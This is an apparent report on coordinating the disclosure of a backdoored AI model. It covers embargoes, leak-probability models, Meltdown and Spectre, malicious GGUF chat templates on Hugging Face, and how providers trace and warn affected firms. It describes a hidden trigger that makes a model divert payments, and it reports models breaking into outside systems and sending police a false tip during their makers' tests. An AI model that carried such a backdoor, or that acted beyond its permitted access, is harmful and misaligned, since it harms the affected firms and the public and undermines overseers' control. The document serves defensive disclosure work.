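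The parties then agree on a date for disclosure. In software, vendors commonly get 90 days to prepare a fix. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw against users, the deadline is seven days, with a three-day grace period, under the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. A backdoor that somebody has already used is just as urgent. Manion also advised shorter embargoes for cases that involve more parties, partly because the parties work at different speeds and a vendor whose patch is ready will want to release it. Legal deadlines may require a regulated firm to tell its supervisor before the embargo ends.

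While the embargo lasts, the parties exchange drafts of the advisory and check them against their own systems. FIRST advises them to encrypt messages, acknowledge each one, keep more than one contact at every organisation, and choose one lead if several coordinators take part. The date from which the model was compromised needs the most careful checking, because every firm will use it to decide how far back to search.

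Everyone then publishes together. FIRST warns that one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products. Similarly, a hub can reveal a compromise by removing a popular model's files, as can a provider by abruptly withdrawing a version. Customers and reporters will notice, so the advisory has to be ready at the same time.

If the finding leaks, FIRST advises the vendor to contact the finder to establish how much has leaked, set a new timetable and publish an interim advisory with whatever protective measures exist. Somebody should draft that advisory on the first day of the embargo. It can already include the main instruction for a compromised model, which is to stop using the affected versions, whereas an interim advisory for a software bug may contain little that users can act on.

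### Which order of events is best

In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, Householder and Spring (2022) developed a state model for judging how well a disclosure went by the order in which six events happened. The right-hand column of the table adapts these events to the payment backdoor.

| Event | Meaning for software | Meaning for the payment backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| V, vendor aware | The maker learns of the flaw | The provider receives the report |
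| F, fix ready | A patch exists | A clean replacement or tested fallback exists |
| D, fix deployed | Users have the patch | Firms have switched to the replacement or fallback |
| P, public aware | The flaw is public knowledge | A newspaper or a CVE record names the model |
| X, exploit public | Anyone can obtain a working attack | Somebody publishes the trigger |
| A, attacks observed | Attackers use the flaw | Attackers use the trigger to divert a payment |

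A history is one complete ordering of the six. There are 6! = 720 ways to arrange them, but CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* sets out three constraints:

- V comes before F, and F before D, because a vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about and users cannot install a fix that does not exist.
- V comes before P or immediately after it, on the assumption that vendors know at least as much as the public.
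- P comes before X or immediately after it, because publishing an exploit also informs the public.

The fixed order of V, F and D leaves 120 arrangements, and the other two constraints reduce these to 70.

Some of the 70 possible histories are much better than others. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists twelve preferred orderings of pairs of events. Nine put the vendor's awareness, the fix and its deployment each before public awareness, a public exploit and attacks. Two put public awareness before a public exploit and before attacks, because users often have to act for themselves and need to know that they should. The last puts a public exploit before attacks. This is not an argument for publishing exploits; CERT/CC reasons that attackers have a greater advantage when they use a method nobody else has seen.

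A history satisfies all twelve preferences if its events happen in this order: the vendor learns of the vulnerability (V), a fix is ready (F), the fix is deployed (D), the public learns of the vulnerability (P), an exploit becomes public (X) and attacks are observed (A). The order A, X, P, V, F, D satisfies none. Organisers of an exercise can score players against the same twelve preferences.

A provider may also get a good result by luck. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each ordering of events would occur if every possible next event were equally likely at each stage. The vendor would learn of the flaw before any attacks 75% of the time. A fix would be ready before the public knew of the flaw 11% of the time, and deployed before the public knew 3.7% of the time. A provider therefore deserves much more credit for protecting its users before the flaw became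 public than for learning of it before the first attack.

Software vendors have a fix ready before disclosure far more often than chance would predict. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came before disclosure in 268 of 312 cases (86%) and after it in 6%. The record may look worse in a more varied sample, since Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the state model to a wider range of flaws than an earlier single-vendor collection covered and found less skilful disclosure overall.

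The state model has events for vendor awareness and public awareness, but none for an inheriting firm that hears privately in between. In the invented case, the 200 online customers and the 100 firms with downloaded copies have the same order of events up to the newspaper story, although the online customers heard a day earlier. CERT/CC acknowledges that the model covers the order of events but not their timing. Anyone using it for a shared AI model would need to add a seventh event for when the inheriting firm learns, and record the hour.

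For cases with many parties, CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* tracks a separate history for each vendor and product. In one case it discusses, four of five vendors have a fix ready and the fifth does not. Current practice is roughly to follow the majority, with some allowance for how many users the fifth vendor has and how much they could lose. Applied to the 300 firms, a majority rule would favour publication as soon as the 200 online customers were safe, regardless of the other 100. CERT/CC also proposes that results across the parties should have a high median and a low variance. Here the median would be high because two thirds of the firms did well, so the poor results for the rest would show up only in the variance.

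### When there is no fix

The preference for having a fix before going public rests on the idea that the public can do nothing until one exists. If nobody can remove the backdoor and no clean replacement appears, a fix is never ready (F) or deployed (D), and six of the twelve preferences cannot be met. If attackers also used the trigger before the provider heard of it, three more cannot be met. The remaining three are that the provider learns before the public does, that the provider learns before the trigger is public, and that the public learns before the trigger is public.

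An embargo that ends on a fixed date, whether or not a fix is ready, can leave firms that inherited the compromise without a remedy unless they have an alternative. Software projects have already faced similar waits. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined flaws in packages from Maven, a repository of Java packages that other programs depend on. For 106 of these flaws, the fixed release came after the public record, and projects that used the package waited weeks to months for it.

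Firms using a compromised model often have ways to protect themselves. They can go back to a clean earlier version, move to another provider's model, or switch the model off and accept that some work will stop. They can also hand the task to staff or to a simple rule, such as blocking any payment whose account number differs from the instruction. FIRST recommends offering protective measures of this kind even when they degrade the service.

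If a tested fallback counts as a ready fix (F), the state model becomes useful again, and it no longer requires the vendor to know of the flaw before a fix is ready. A bank can test a fallback years before anyone discovers a backdoor. It then needs only a warning, which it can act on within minutes or hours. This weakens the case for a long embargo, whose main purpose is to give somebody time to prepare a fix.

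A fallback model may derive from the compromised one under a different name. If the fallback is manual checking, staff can check hundreds of payments a day but perhaps not hundreds of thousands. If most of the 300 firms switch to the same alternative provider, it may run short of capacity. A firm that has never practised the switch should treat its fallback as unproven, since F requires one that works.

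CERT/CC distinguishes vendors that can deploy a fix themselves from those that can only create one. A provider that serves its model online can deploy its own fix, so it could replace the compromised model with a clean version without telling anyone. This would meet the usual aim of fixing a flaw before it becomes public, but customers would not know to look for payments that had already been misdirected.

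### How many parties can keep a secret

Each additional party told about the finding makes a leak more likely. Suppose that every informed party has the same probability p of leaking on any given day, independently of the other parties and of earlier days. One party stays silent for one day with probability 1 − p. With n parties over t days there are n × t chances to leak, so the finding stays secret with probability (1 − p)^(nt).

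For illustration, the table assumes p = 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000 per party per day.

| Informed parties | Secret survives 1 day | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 93% | 64% |
| 50 | 98% | 70% | 11% |
| 300 | 86% | 12% | Under 0.001% |

The chance that the finding stays secret depends only on n × t, the number of party-days. At this rate, the chance falls to 90% after about 210 party-days, which is three weeks for ten parties but only about 17 hours for 300. Telling people in stages therefore helps a great deal. If ten parties know for the first 13 days and all 300 know on the 14th, the total is 430 party-days and the chance of secrecy is 81%, compared with 12% if all 300 know from the start.

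p matters a good deal. At 0.0001, 300 parties would keep the secret for 14 days about 66% of the time. Some evidence suggests that experienced vendors are at least this discreet. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. If 10,000 of those cases had involved ten parties for 14 days each, a p of 0.0005 would have produced nearly 700 leaks. But many cases involve only one vendor, and few interest the press. A payments firm that has never taken part in an embargo may also be less careful than a software vendor that does so monthly.

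The formula's weaker assumption is that firms leak independently. Firms share contractors, lawyers and chat groups, so one careless message can cause leaks at several of them at once. This can make complete secrecy more likely than the formula suggests, because the leaks are concentrated in fewer cases. The formula also omits factors that make secrecy less likely. The daily risk probably rises towards the release date as more staff prepare for it. Preparations can also reveal the secret without anyone talking, since outsiders would probably notice 300 firms abandoning the same model in one afternoon.

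Someone outside the group may also find the flaw. Google and the security company Codenomicon both discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, at about the same time. When the second report arrived, the OpenSSL team assumed the first had leaked and quickly went public. CERT/CC calls this a coordination failure. The formula doesn't account for such discoveries or for the attacker who planted the backdoor.

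### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-documented test of a large embargo involved flaws in computer processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. Wrong predictions leave traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can work out off-limits data from them, such as another user's passwords. The first three variants of this problem were named Meltdown and Spectre. They affected nearly every modern computer, and shared cloud servers were at particular risk. A huge number of organisations had inherited a defect from a handful of suppliers, as they would with a compromised AI model.

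| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Researchers, among them Jann Horn of Project Zero, report the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's own incident response team hears, 45 days later |
| Late October | Microsoft tells the group that it can attack through a web browser; work on browsers begins |
| Early November | Chipmakers, researchers and a few affected vendors meet in person |
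| End of November | Red Hat officially hears |
| 3 December | A team in Graz, Austria, completes an exploit of its own and emails Intel |
| 3 January 2018 | The flaws become public |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned release date |

The delay at Google was a mistake. According to TechTarget, the chipmakers assumed that Horn had told colleagues, although the researchers had said otherwise in their report. The chipmakers also communicated poorly with one another, which hurt the vendors that depended on them. Matt Linton of Google recalled that until the November meeting, "we were all afraid to talk to one another". At that meeting the companies began to share their work directly, and a Google engineer explained a protective technique to Microsoft and other vendors. Robinson had to press for other commercial Linux companies to be included, although they helped develop the fixes.

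Accounts differ on who controlled the embargo. Linton said the chipmakers owned it and decided whom to tell. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, the companies mostly said in letters to Congress that Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting them. Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs* adds that Google extended its usual 90-day deadline twice, to 3 January and then to 9 January, and left the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments. Dividing responsibility this way makes it more likely that someone won't be notified, since each side can believe it is the other's job.

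None of the companies told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the US government's response team, about Meltdown and Spectre before 3 January. Intel's reason, AppleInsider reported, was that no attacker had exploited the flaws. The companies also left out health care organisations, manufacturers and energy firms, and Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) describes a congressional committee asking why. Intel replied that the risk to industrial control systems was probably low.

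Chinese companies were among the customers told early about Spectre and Meltdown. Nextgov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs* reports that witnesses told senators those companies had probably passed the information to Chinese officials. The witnesses offered no proof that officials in China received or used it. Senator Bill Nelson called it "totally unacceptable" that such customers had heard before the US government (Bay News 9, 2018). His complaint about the order of notification holds even without that proof, because the companies disclosing the flaws chose which customers to tell based on commercial relationships and had no plan for notifying governments.

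The secret came out mainly through the repair work, because Linux runs most cloud servers and its developers make their changes in public. Willison (2018), in *14th January 2018*, highlights one observer's remark that a change to how Linux handled memory looked like a security patch made under deadline pressure. Others drew the same conclusion, press speculation grew, and Intel had to respond on 3 January, six days before the planned disclosure date. The flaws had been close to exposure in other ways too. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) reports that the Graz team waited nine days for Intel to answer its email, then learned that the company already knew.

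The companies did remarkably well by the standard of the leak formula. At p = 0.0005, the formula gives even ten organisations only a 34% chance of keeping the secret for the 216 days from report to publication, and dozens eventually took part. Eric Doerr of Microsoft called it "honestly shocking" that the secret had lasted so long with thousands of people involved. However, the formula does not account for the visibility of the work itself, which the organisations could not hide by being discreet.

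The six lost days did real harm. All About Circuits reported that engineers were still testing their patches. Some early fixes made computers unstable or stopped them from starting, and Microsoft's first Meltdown updates for two versions of Windows created a new vulnerability that let any user take complete control. Manion attributed these failures to the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, to lack of time. Firms outside the embargo had not prepared at all. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, two committee chairmen stressed the risk to companies that must test patches at length before applying them.

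Manion judged the process reasonably successful overall but thought the companies had gone too far to prevent an early leak. CERT/CC would have told more vendors and more of those responsible for critical infrastructure, accepting a higher risk of a leak. That lesson is sensible for AI models too, except that firms with a fallback can begin to protect themselves the day they hear, whereas the processor vendors needed months to engineer a repair.

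### Project Zero's early announcements

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial policy of announcing that a flaw exists before releasing the technical details (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the name of the vendor or project that received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. If the vendor fixes the flaw within the 90 days, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline.

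Willis meant the change to address what he called the upstream patch gap, the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the products of companies further down the chain. After an early announcement, those companies know to ask their supplier about the flaw. Software vendors and makers of derivative models face a similar problem when they inherit a compromised model and hear nothing from its provider.

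The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of reports, showed 57 fixed flaws for the year, with repair times from less than a day to 101 days. Six other reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android or Pixel products. The list was also meant to show how long a fix takes to reach a user's device, but the date it did so was "Unknown" for 46 of the 57. The list makes slow suppliers visible, including Google itself. There is no comparison group, so the figures cannot show whether the announcements shortened the gap.

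Willis expected the announcements to draw more attention to unfixed flaws but denied that they would help attackers, because they contain nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaws. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Policy and Disclosure* (2025) disagreed, arguing that a small open-source project may make only a few security-related changes in 90 days, so anyone who knows that a flaw exists can quickly find the change that fixes it. The objection is plausible for open code. A similar objection applies to downloadable models, because an attacker who learns that a particular model has a backdoor can run a scanner such as Microsoft's on its files to look for the trigger.

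### Early public notice or staged notice

FIRST describes a middle way between secrecy and full publication. The finder or vendor announces which product is affected, the worst that could happen and where further advice will appear, without hinting at how to exploit the flaw. In April 2016 the OpenSSL project gave five days' notice of a release that would fix several serious flaws, so that users could have staff ready. FIRST notes that such notices are common when many vendors are affected and secrecy is hard to maintain.

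The case for early public notice is stronger for a compromised model than for most software. A public notice to stop using the model can reach firms that are not on any customer list, and they can follow it without technical details.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes traditional embargoes less effective. If one person's AI system has found a flaw, someone else's may well find it soon. *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Linux kernel developers now publicly fix flaws found with AI and leave only the details of exploitation out of the published change.

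Openness can also do harm. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, describes six Linux flaws that became public in October 2026. For one of them, a working method of taking full control of a computer was published before developers had merged a fix. Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. A hasty notice that a model is compromised could also be wrong. If the researcher's demonstration turns out to be an ordinary error, 300 firms will have switched off a sound model and may be slower to react to the next warning. A notice also alerts the attacker, who may use the trigger as often as possible before firms respond.

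A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, took the opposite position from the Linux developers, arguing that nobody should publicly disclose a flaw that has no fix unless an exploit appears. This argument works for a design weakness that no attacker has noticed, but it applies poorly to a backdoor, because whoever planted the backdoor already has an exploit.

Staged notice gives the provider time to confirm the report and prepare a replacement, and it keeps the number of party-days low. The main objection is that it favours those told first. A bank that hears a day early can stop its losses while its rivals continue to send money to a thief, and it could present itself to customers as the safer choice. Large customers are the most likely to be told early, since they have a named contact at the provider. The problem is harder with governments. Manion thought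 the companies should have told the US government about Meltdown and Spectre sooner, and possibly other governments too, but asked which governments a vendor should include when they are both customers and regulators.

A provider can partly address the problems of early disclosure by choosing recipients for what they are able to do, giving them only the information they need, and forbidding them to use it for anything but defence. Linton described criteria for choosing recipients for Meltdown and Spectre, including whether an organisation maintained an operating system or designed chips. Manion knew of no leak by the US government's response teams, so his experience gives little support to the fear that governments will leak. But advance notice has to be long enough to be useful. A Microsoft programme gave qualified governments five days' warning, and Meltdown and Spectre became public six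 days early, so a warning five days before the planned date would have come too late.

Keeping the early stage short does more for fairness than any of these rules. In the invented case, the provider took 72 hours to confirm the trigger. Suppose ten parties knew during that time, including the researcher, the provider, a coordinator, the model hub and the makers of the best-known derivatives. That is 30 party-days, and at the assumed rate there would be a 98.5% chance that the finding stayed secret. At hour 72, the provider could write to its online customers and publish a limited notice at the same time, naming the bad versions and telling firms to remove them from any process that handles payments. In the original timeline, the 300 firms used the model without warning for a total of 9,600 firm-hours after the provider confirmed the backdoor. The notice would eliminate those hours for any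 firm that read it at once.

This plan gives criminals the model's name 48 hours earlier than the newspaper did, and the provider may have no replacement ready. Some firms, such as a bank that processes wages for half a city, might also be unable to safely stop using the model immediately. The provider could warn a few such firms some hours ahead, as Manion suggests for critical infrastructure. Afterwards it could publish who was told and when, so that others can judge whether the exceptions were justified.

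## Tracing and warning the firms that run the model

A provider needs contact details for every firm it wants to warn. It already has most of them for firms that use the model online. Nobody has a full list of the firms with downloaded copies, so the provider and the hub have to assemble a partial one from records kept for other purposes and rely on a public warning to reach the rest.

### Which records lead to which firms

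In the invented case, the provider can use customer accounts to warn the 200 firms that use the online service. If it keeps usage logs, it can also see which accounts sent requests to a bad version and on which days, so it can tell each firm when it was exposed. But the warning goes to whoever opened the account, who may be a reseller, a cloud platform or a developer who has since left. A bank that uses the model inside a software vendor's product has no account with the provider and depends on the vendor to pass the warning on.

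Download logs are much less useful for tracing users. Hugging Face lets people download most public models without logging in, which leaves little more than a network address to trace. A publisher can instead gate a model, requiring users to log in and share their username and email address before downloading it. This inconveniences users somewhat but gives the publisher a mailing list for a recall.

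Download totals are a poor guide even to the number of people affected. A firm that downloads a file once and shares it through an internal library can expose hundreds of staff. Düzgün's claim in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that there can be no more affected users than downloads therefore holds only for people who download the file themselves. Totals can also be fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI model that reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure that somebody had almost certainly inflated.

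A model hub can find the makers of derivative models if they declared which model theirs was built from. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the parent in a field called "base_model", and the site uses these entries to list fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions under the original. The makers have accounts, so the hub can write to them and they can post a warning on their own pages. The field does not show which firms run the derivatives, and it misses derivatives that people keep private or host elsewhere. It also relies on uploaders to fill it in honestly and carefully.

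The number of possible derivatives is large. In November 2026, 226,310 of Hugging Face's 3,273,389 public model repositories held files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). People usually make a GGUF file by converting and compressing somebody else's model. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* estimates that this can make the model 50–75% smaller.

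A model's name cannot replace a record of its parent model. One of the five rigged models in the Malspark case had "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF" in its title. This suggests that one person altered a Qwen model to refuse fewer requests and another converted it to GGUF. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that a well-known model's name in a repository title does not prove any connection with its maker.

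Gaps in the family tree make distant derivatives harder to trace than direct ones. If each maker correctly declares the parent model with probability q, independently of the others, the provider can trace a derivative k steps from the original with probability q^k. When q is 0.8, the provider can find 80% of direct derivatives but only 51% of those three steps away.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a product or a firm's systems. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, both have fields for models. A firm with such an inventory can look up the compromised model in its own records, so the provider doesn't need to find the firm. If a vendor supplies an inventory with its product, its customers can check for the model too. This doesn't work for models that nobody recorded, or for products whose vendors keep the components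 secret.

Even for ordinary software, inventories often fail to link a flawed component to the products that contain it. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make this hard, and suggested putting PURLs in the inventory and searching for those. A PURL is a standard address that gives a package's source, name and version, and the format covers models on Hugging Face. Searching by PURL would work well for the 60 firms that run the model as published. The 40 firms with derivatives would need an inventory that also lists the parent model, since a derivative has its own PURL.

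File hashes can also identify exact copies on other services. Cornelißen found one of the rigged models on Ollama, a service for downloading and running models, by comparing a hash in Ollama's file listing with that of the known bad file, which didn't require downloading the model. But the comparison fails if the file has been edited even slightly. ThreatRoundup reports that one attacker replaced the chat templates in two models twice in a day. Because the template is part of a GGUF file, each replacement changed the file's hash while the weights stayed the same.

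For a backdoor in the weights, the provider should therefore also publish hashes of the individual blocks of weights. These would still match if someone renamed the model or changed its template, and they would match any blocks that a fine-tuner left untouched. Compression changes the weights, so these hashes would fail to match compressed copies too. A hub could check the hashes against every model it hosts, which no single firm can do.

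Signatures do little to help find the firms that run a model, because they show who released a file, not who holds a copy. A provider can withdraw its signature from a compromised version, but this protects only firms whose software checks for withdrawn signatures before loading a model.

### The Malspark case as a test of withdrawal

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found the five models described earlier, whose chat templates tried to get users or AI agents to run malicious commands. The scan read only the beginnings and ends of the GGUF files, without downloading the models. Düzgün then checked the results by hand to exclude security tests and research samples.

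*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date by which the hub had acted and a later download count. The sequence below combines these with the other accounts.

| Date | Event | Downloads from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 21–24 November | Two accounts upload the five models | |
| 26 November | One attacker activates the trap in two of them; Malspark runs its scan | 1,502 |
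| 27 November | Malspark publishes its findings, with all five models still online | 2,428 |
| 28 November | Hugging Face has disabled all five | 2,807 |
| 29 November | Ollama still offers a copy of one | |

It is less clear when anyone told Hugging Face, because neither Faisal nor Local Model Watch gives a date for a private report. The findings were public on 27 November, so Hugging Face acted within about a day of publication. It has been as quick in other cases. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes 13 malicious repositories that Hugging Face disabled on 24 November, the day the first of them appeared.

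The one-day delay still mattered, because 1,305 of the 2,807 downloads (46%) came after the scan. Researchers or automated tools probably made some of these, and the manual checks took up part of the day. But a hub could have prevented many of them by suspending downloads while it investigated.

Neither account mentions a message from Hugging Face to people who had already downloaded the files. Those people still had the files on their computers and had to learn of the danger from Malspark or the press.

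When Cornelißen checked on 29 November, at least a day after Hugging Face removed the model, Ollama still hosted a copy with 173 downloads. Its owner had uploaded it under a different name, so a search for the original title would have missed it. A hub that removes a model could send the model's hashes to other hubs the same day, which would have caught this copy.

Hugging Face had also known about the general method for 17 months. TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face* reports that in June 2025 Pillar Security described it to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models. Neither company classed it as a direct vulnerability, and both left users to vet the models.

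This test was easy in some respects because the rigged models were less than a week old, came from little-known accounts and had no legitimate customers to disrupt. A compromised version of a leading provider's model might be in use for months and have thousands of derivatives before anybody noticed.

### How quickly AI companies told outsiders in 2026

In the cases in the table below, models broke into outside systems or sent false information during their makers' own tests and internal use. Nobody had tampered with these models, but the cases still provide evidence of how long AI companies take to tell outsiders that a model has affected them.

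| Case | Model acted | Company told the outsider | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Anthropic, earliest of three intrusions | April | Late July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, a fourth intrusion | January | August or later | At least 6 months |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |

OpenAI's models carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials the next day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an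 OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and announced the incident on 21 July.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* put the delay at roughly ten days. Only about one of those days came after the alert on 19 July. But on 27 June, OpenAI staff had already investigated suspicious activity by agents in the same type of test and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

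Anthropic's delays were longer, again mainly because it did not know about the intrusions. CyberScoop reports that the company began reviewing its records the week before it announced three intrusions, and notified the affected organisations the week of the announcement. Two of the three had not noticed anything. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest incidents to April. The review also missed some records. Anthropic found a fourth intrusion in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

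In October Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It sent the tip on 18 July (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*), and Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip had gone to a spam folder, which limited the harm, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

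In the intrusion cases, better monitoring would have saved far more time than sending notification letters sooner. A provider whose downloadable model is compromised is in a worse position than either company was, because it has no record of what the model did on other firms' machines. It therefore has to issue warnings before it has identified the victims. It also cannot expect victims to come forward, since two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first announcement had noticed nothing.

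### What a warning has to contain

A warning has to give the affected versions and their dates, and also explain how a firm can check its own files, how sure the provider is, what to do now and when to expect more information. HiddenLayer's notice about the fake OpenAI model covers much of this. It lists the affected repositories and file hashes, says that anyone who ran the files on Windows should treat the computer as fully compromised, and gives the time of its last update but not of the next one. Hugging Face's July notice also gave users steps to take, but no date for the results of the company's unfinished assessment. A reader asked in a comment below it whether there was a feed for future incident notices.

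Dates of exposure need to be more precise than "since November". In the Malspark case, two models contained hidden malware from the day they were uploaded, but their templates did not prompt users to run it until 26 November. Someone who downloaded a copy before then should still stop using it, but has less reason to expect damage. A firm with a downloaded copy also has its own period of exposure, from the day it installed the bad version to the day it switched it off.

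The provider should state its confidence separately for each claim, because one overall rating would hide the differences between them. For example, it may be certain that its own files contain a backdoor, think it likely that models derived from them do too, and not know whether anyone has used the backdoor.

Advice on interim steps can conflict. ThreatRoundup told people who had downloaded the rigged models to delete them. Cornelißen advised taking the files out of use but keeping them until the firm knows whether it needs them as evidence. Keeping them is better for a firm, which may have to explain its losses to customers or a supervisor. Cornelißen also cautioned that finding no traces of an attack does not prove that nothing happened.

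If the provider gives a time for its next update, firms can decide whether to keep staff on duty. The provider should send that update on time even if it has learned nothing new. In its first warning, it should also say that its search is incomplete, since later checks may find more affected versions or victims, as Anthropic's did.

In the invented case, the provider could send and publish the following warning at hour 72, when it confirms the trigger. The version numbers and dates are also invented.

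> Stop using versions 2.1 and 2.2, and any model made from them, to process payments. A hidden trigger can make the model replace the payee's account details. We have confirmed that the backdoor is in the provider's original files, released on or after 3 March. Models derived from them probably contain it too. We do not know whether anyone has used it, and the provider is still checking other versions. Compare your files with the attached hashes. A match means you have a compromised file, but a fine-tuned, merged, compressed or converted copy may be compromised even if it doesn't match. Switch to your tested fallback, and keep the model files and logs. Check every payment made since you installed the model against the payer's instructions. Forward this warning to anyone you supplied with the model or a product that contains it. We will send an update at 18:00 UTC today, whether or not there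 is news.

For illustration, suppose that the warning reaches the 100 firms as follows and that the newspaper story still appears at hour 120.

| Firms | How they learn | Hour | Firm-hours without warning after hour 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with unmodified copies | The hub has their email addresses | 76 | 80 |
| 25 with unmodified copies | They see the notice and find a match in their inventory or files | 84 | 300 |
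| 15 with unmodified copies | Newspaper | 120 | 720 |
| 12 with derivatives | The derivative's maker forwards the warning | 96 | 288 |
| 28 with derivatives | Newspaper | 120 | 1,344 |

The total is 2,732 firm-hours, down from 4,800 when all 100 firms waited for the newspaper. The 28 firms whose derivatives nobody traced account for just under half of it. If the makers of those derivatives had also forwarded the warning by hour 96, the total would have fallen by another 672 firm-hours. If the provider had instead got all 15 of the remaining firms with unmodified copies to check their files at hour 84, it would have fallen by 540. The provider should therefore ask the hub on the first day to write to every declared maker, put the warning on each derivative's page and search its other files for matching weights.

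## Bodies through which firms share warnings

A firm that nobody has on record as a user of a compromised model can still hear about the compromise from another firm, if both belong to an organisation that passes warnings between its members. The best-known of these organisations are the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), most of which serve one industry, such as finance, health care or energy. A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged industries to create them, and financial firms set up FS-ISAC in 1999.

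### How a warning passes through FS-ISAC

FS-ISAC is a non-profit funded by its members. Banks, insurers, payment companies, exchanges and other financial firms can join, in Europe as well as the United States. It also has a programme for critical suppliers, such as cloud companies, which would be a natural route for an AI provider to send warnings. Retailers can't join, even if they run the same model as a bank.

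Suppose 45 of the 60 EU financial firms in the invented case are members of FS-ISAC. Before the researcher has found anything, one member, a bank, notices that the model sent a payment to the wrong account. Its security team submits a report to FS-ISAC, either under the bank's name or anonymously, with a label that limits who else may see it. FS-ISAC's analysts judge whether the report is credible, compare it with others and send an alert to members, partly through data feeds that security software can read.

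Analysts can easily check a report that comes with a file hash or a suspected trigger. This bank has only a wrong account number that looks like an ordinary made-up answer, so the analysts would have little reason to act until a second bank reported the same number.

The chance of a second report depends on how readily members share. Suppose the backdoor has diverted one payment at each of the 45 members, and each reports it with probability r, independently of the others. The probability that FS-ISAC receives at least two reports is 1 − (1 − r)^45 − 45r(1 − r)^44. This is about 95% if one bank in ten reports, and about 23% if one in fifty does. A sharing body could therefore discover a backdoor that no single member would recognise, but only if members report small oddities as well as confirmed attacks.

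Anonymity encourages such reports but has limits. FS-ISAC can remove the bank's name, but other members may guess it if they know that only one bank of that size uses the model. The report must also leave out the bank's customer details. The thief's account number may count as personal data too if the account belongs to an individual, but it is harder to leave out because it is the only detail that connects the reports.

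### The Traffic Light Protocol

The label on a report usually comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of five labels that FIRST maintains. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the report more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first.

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | What a bank could do with a warning about the payment backdoor |
|---|---|---|
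| TLP:RED | Nobody else | The security officer who received it could not even tell the payments team |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | Switch the model off |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know | Also warn customers whose payments the model handles |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Also tell FS-ISAC and other banks |
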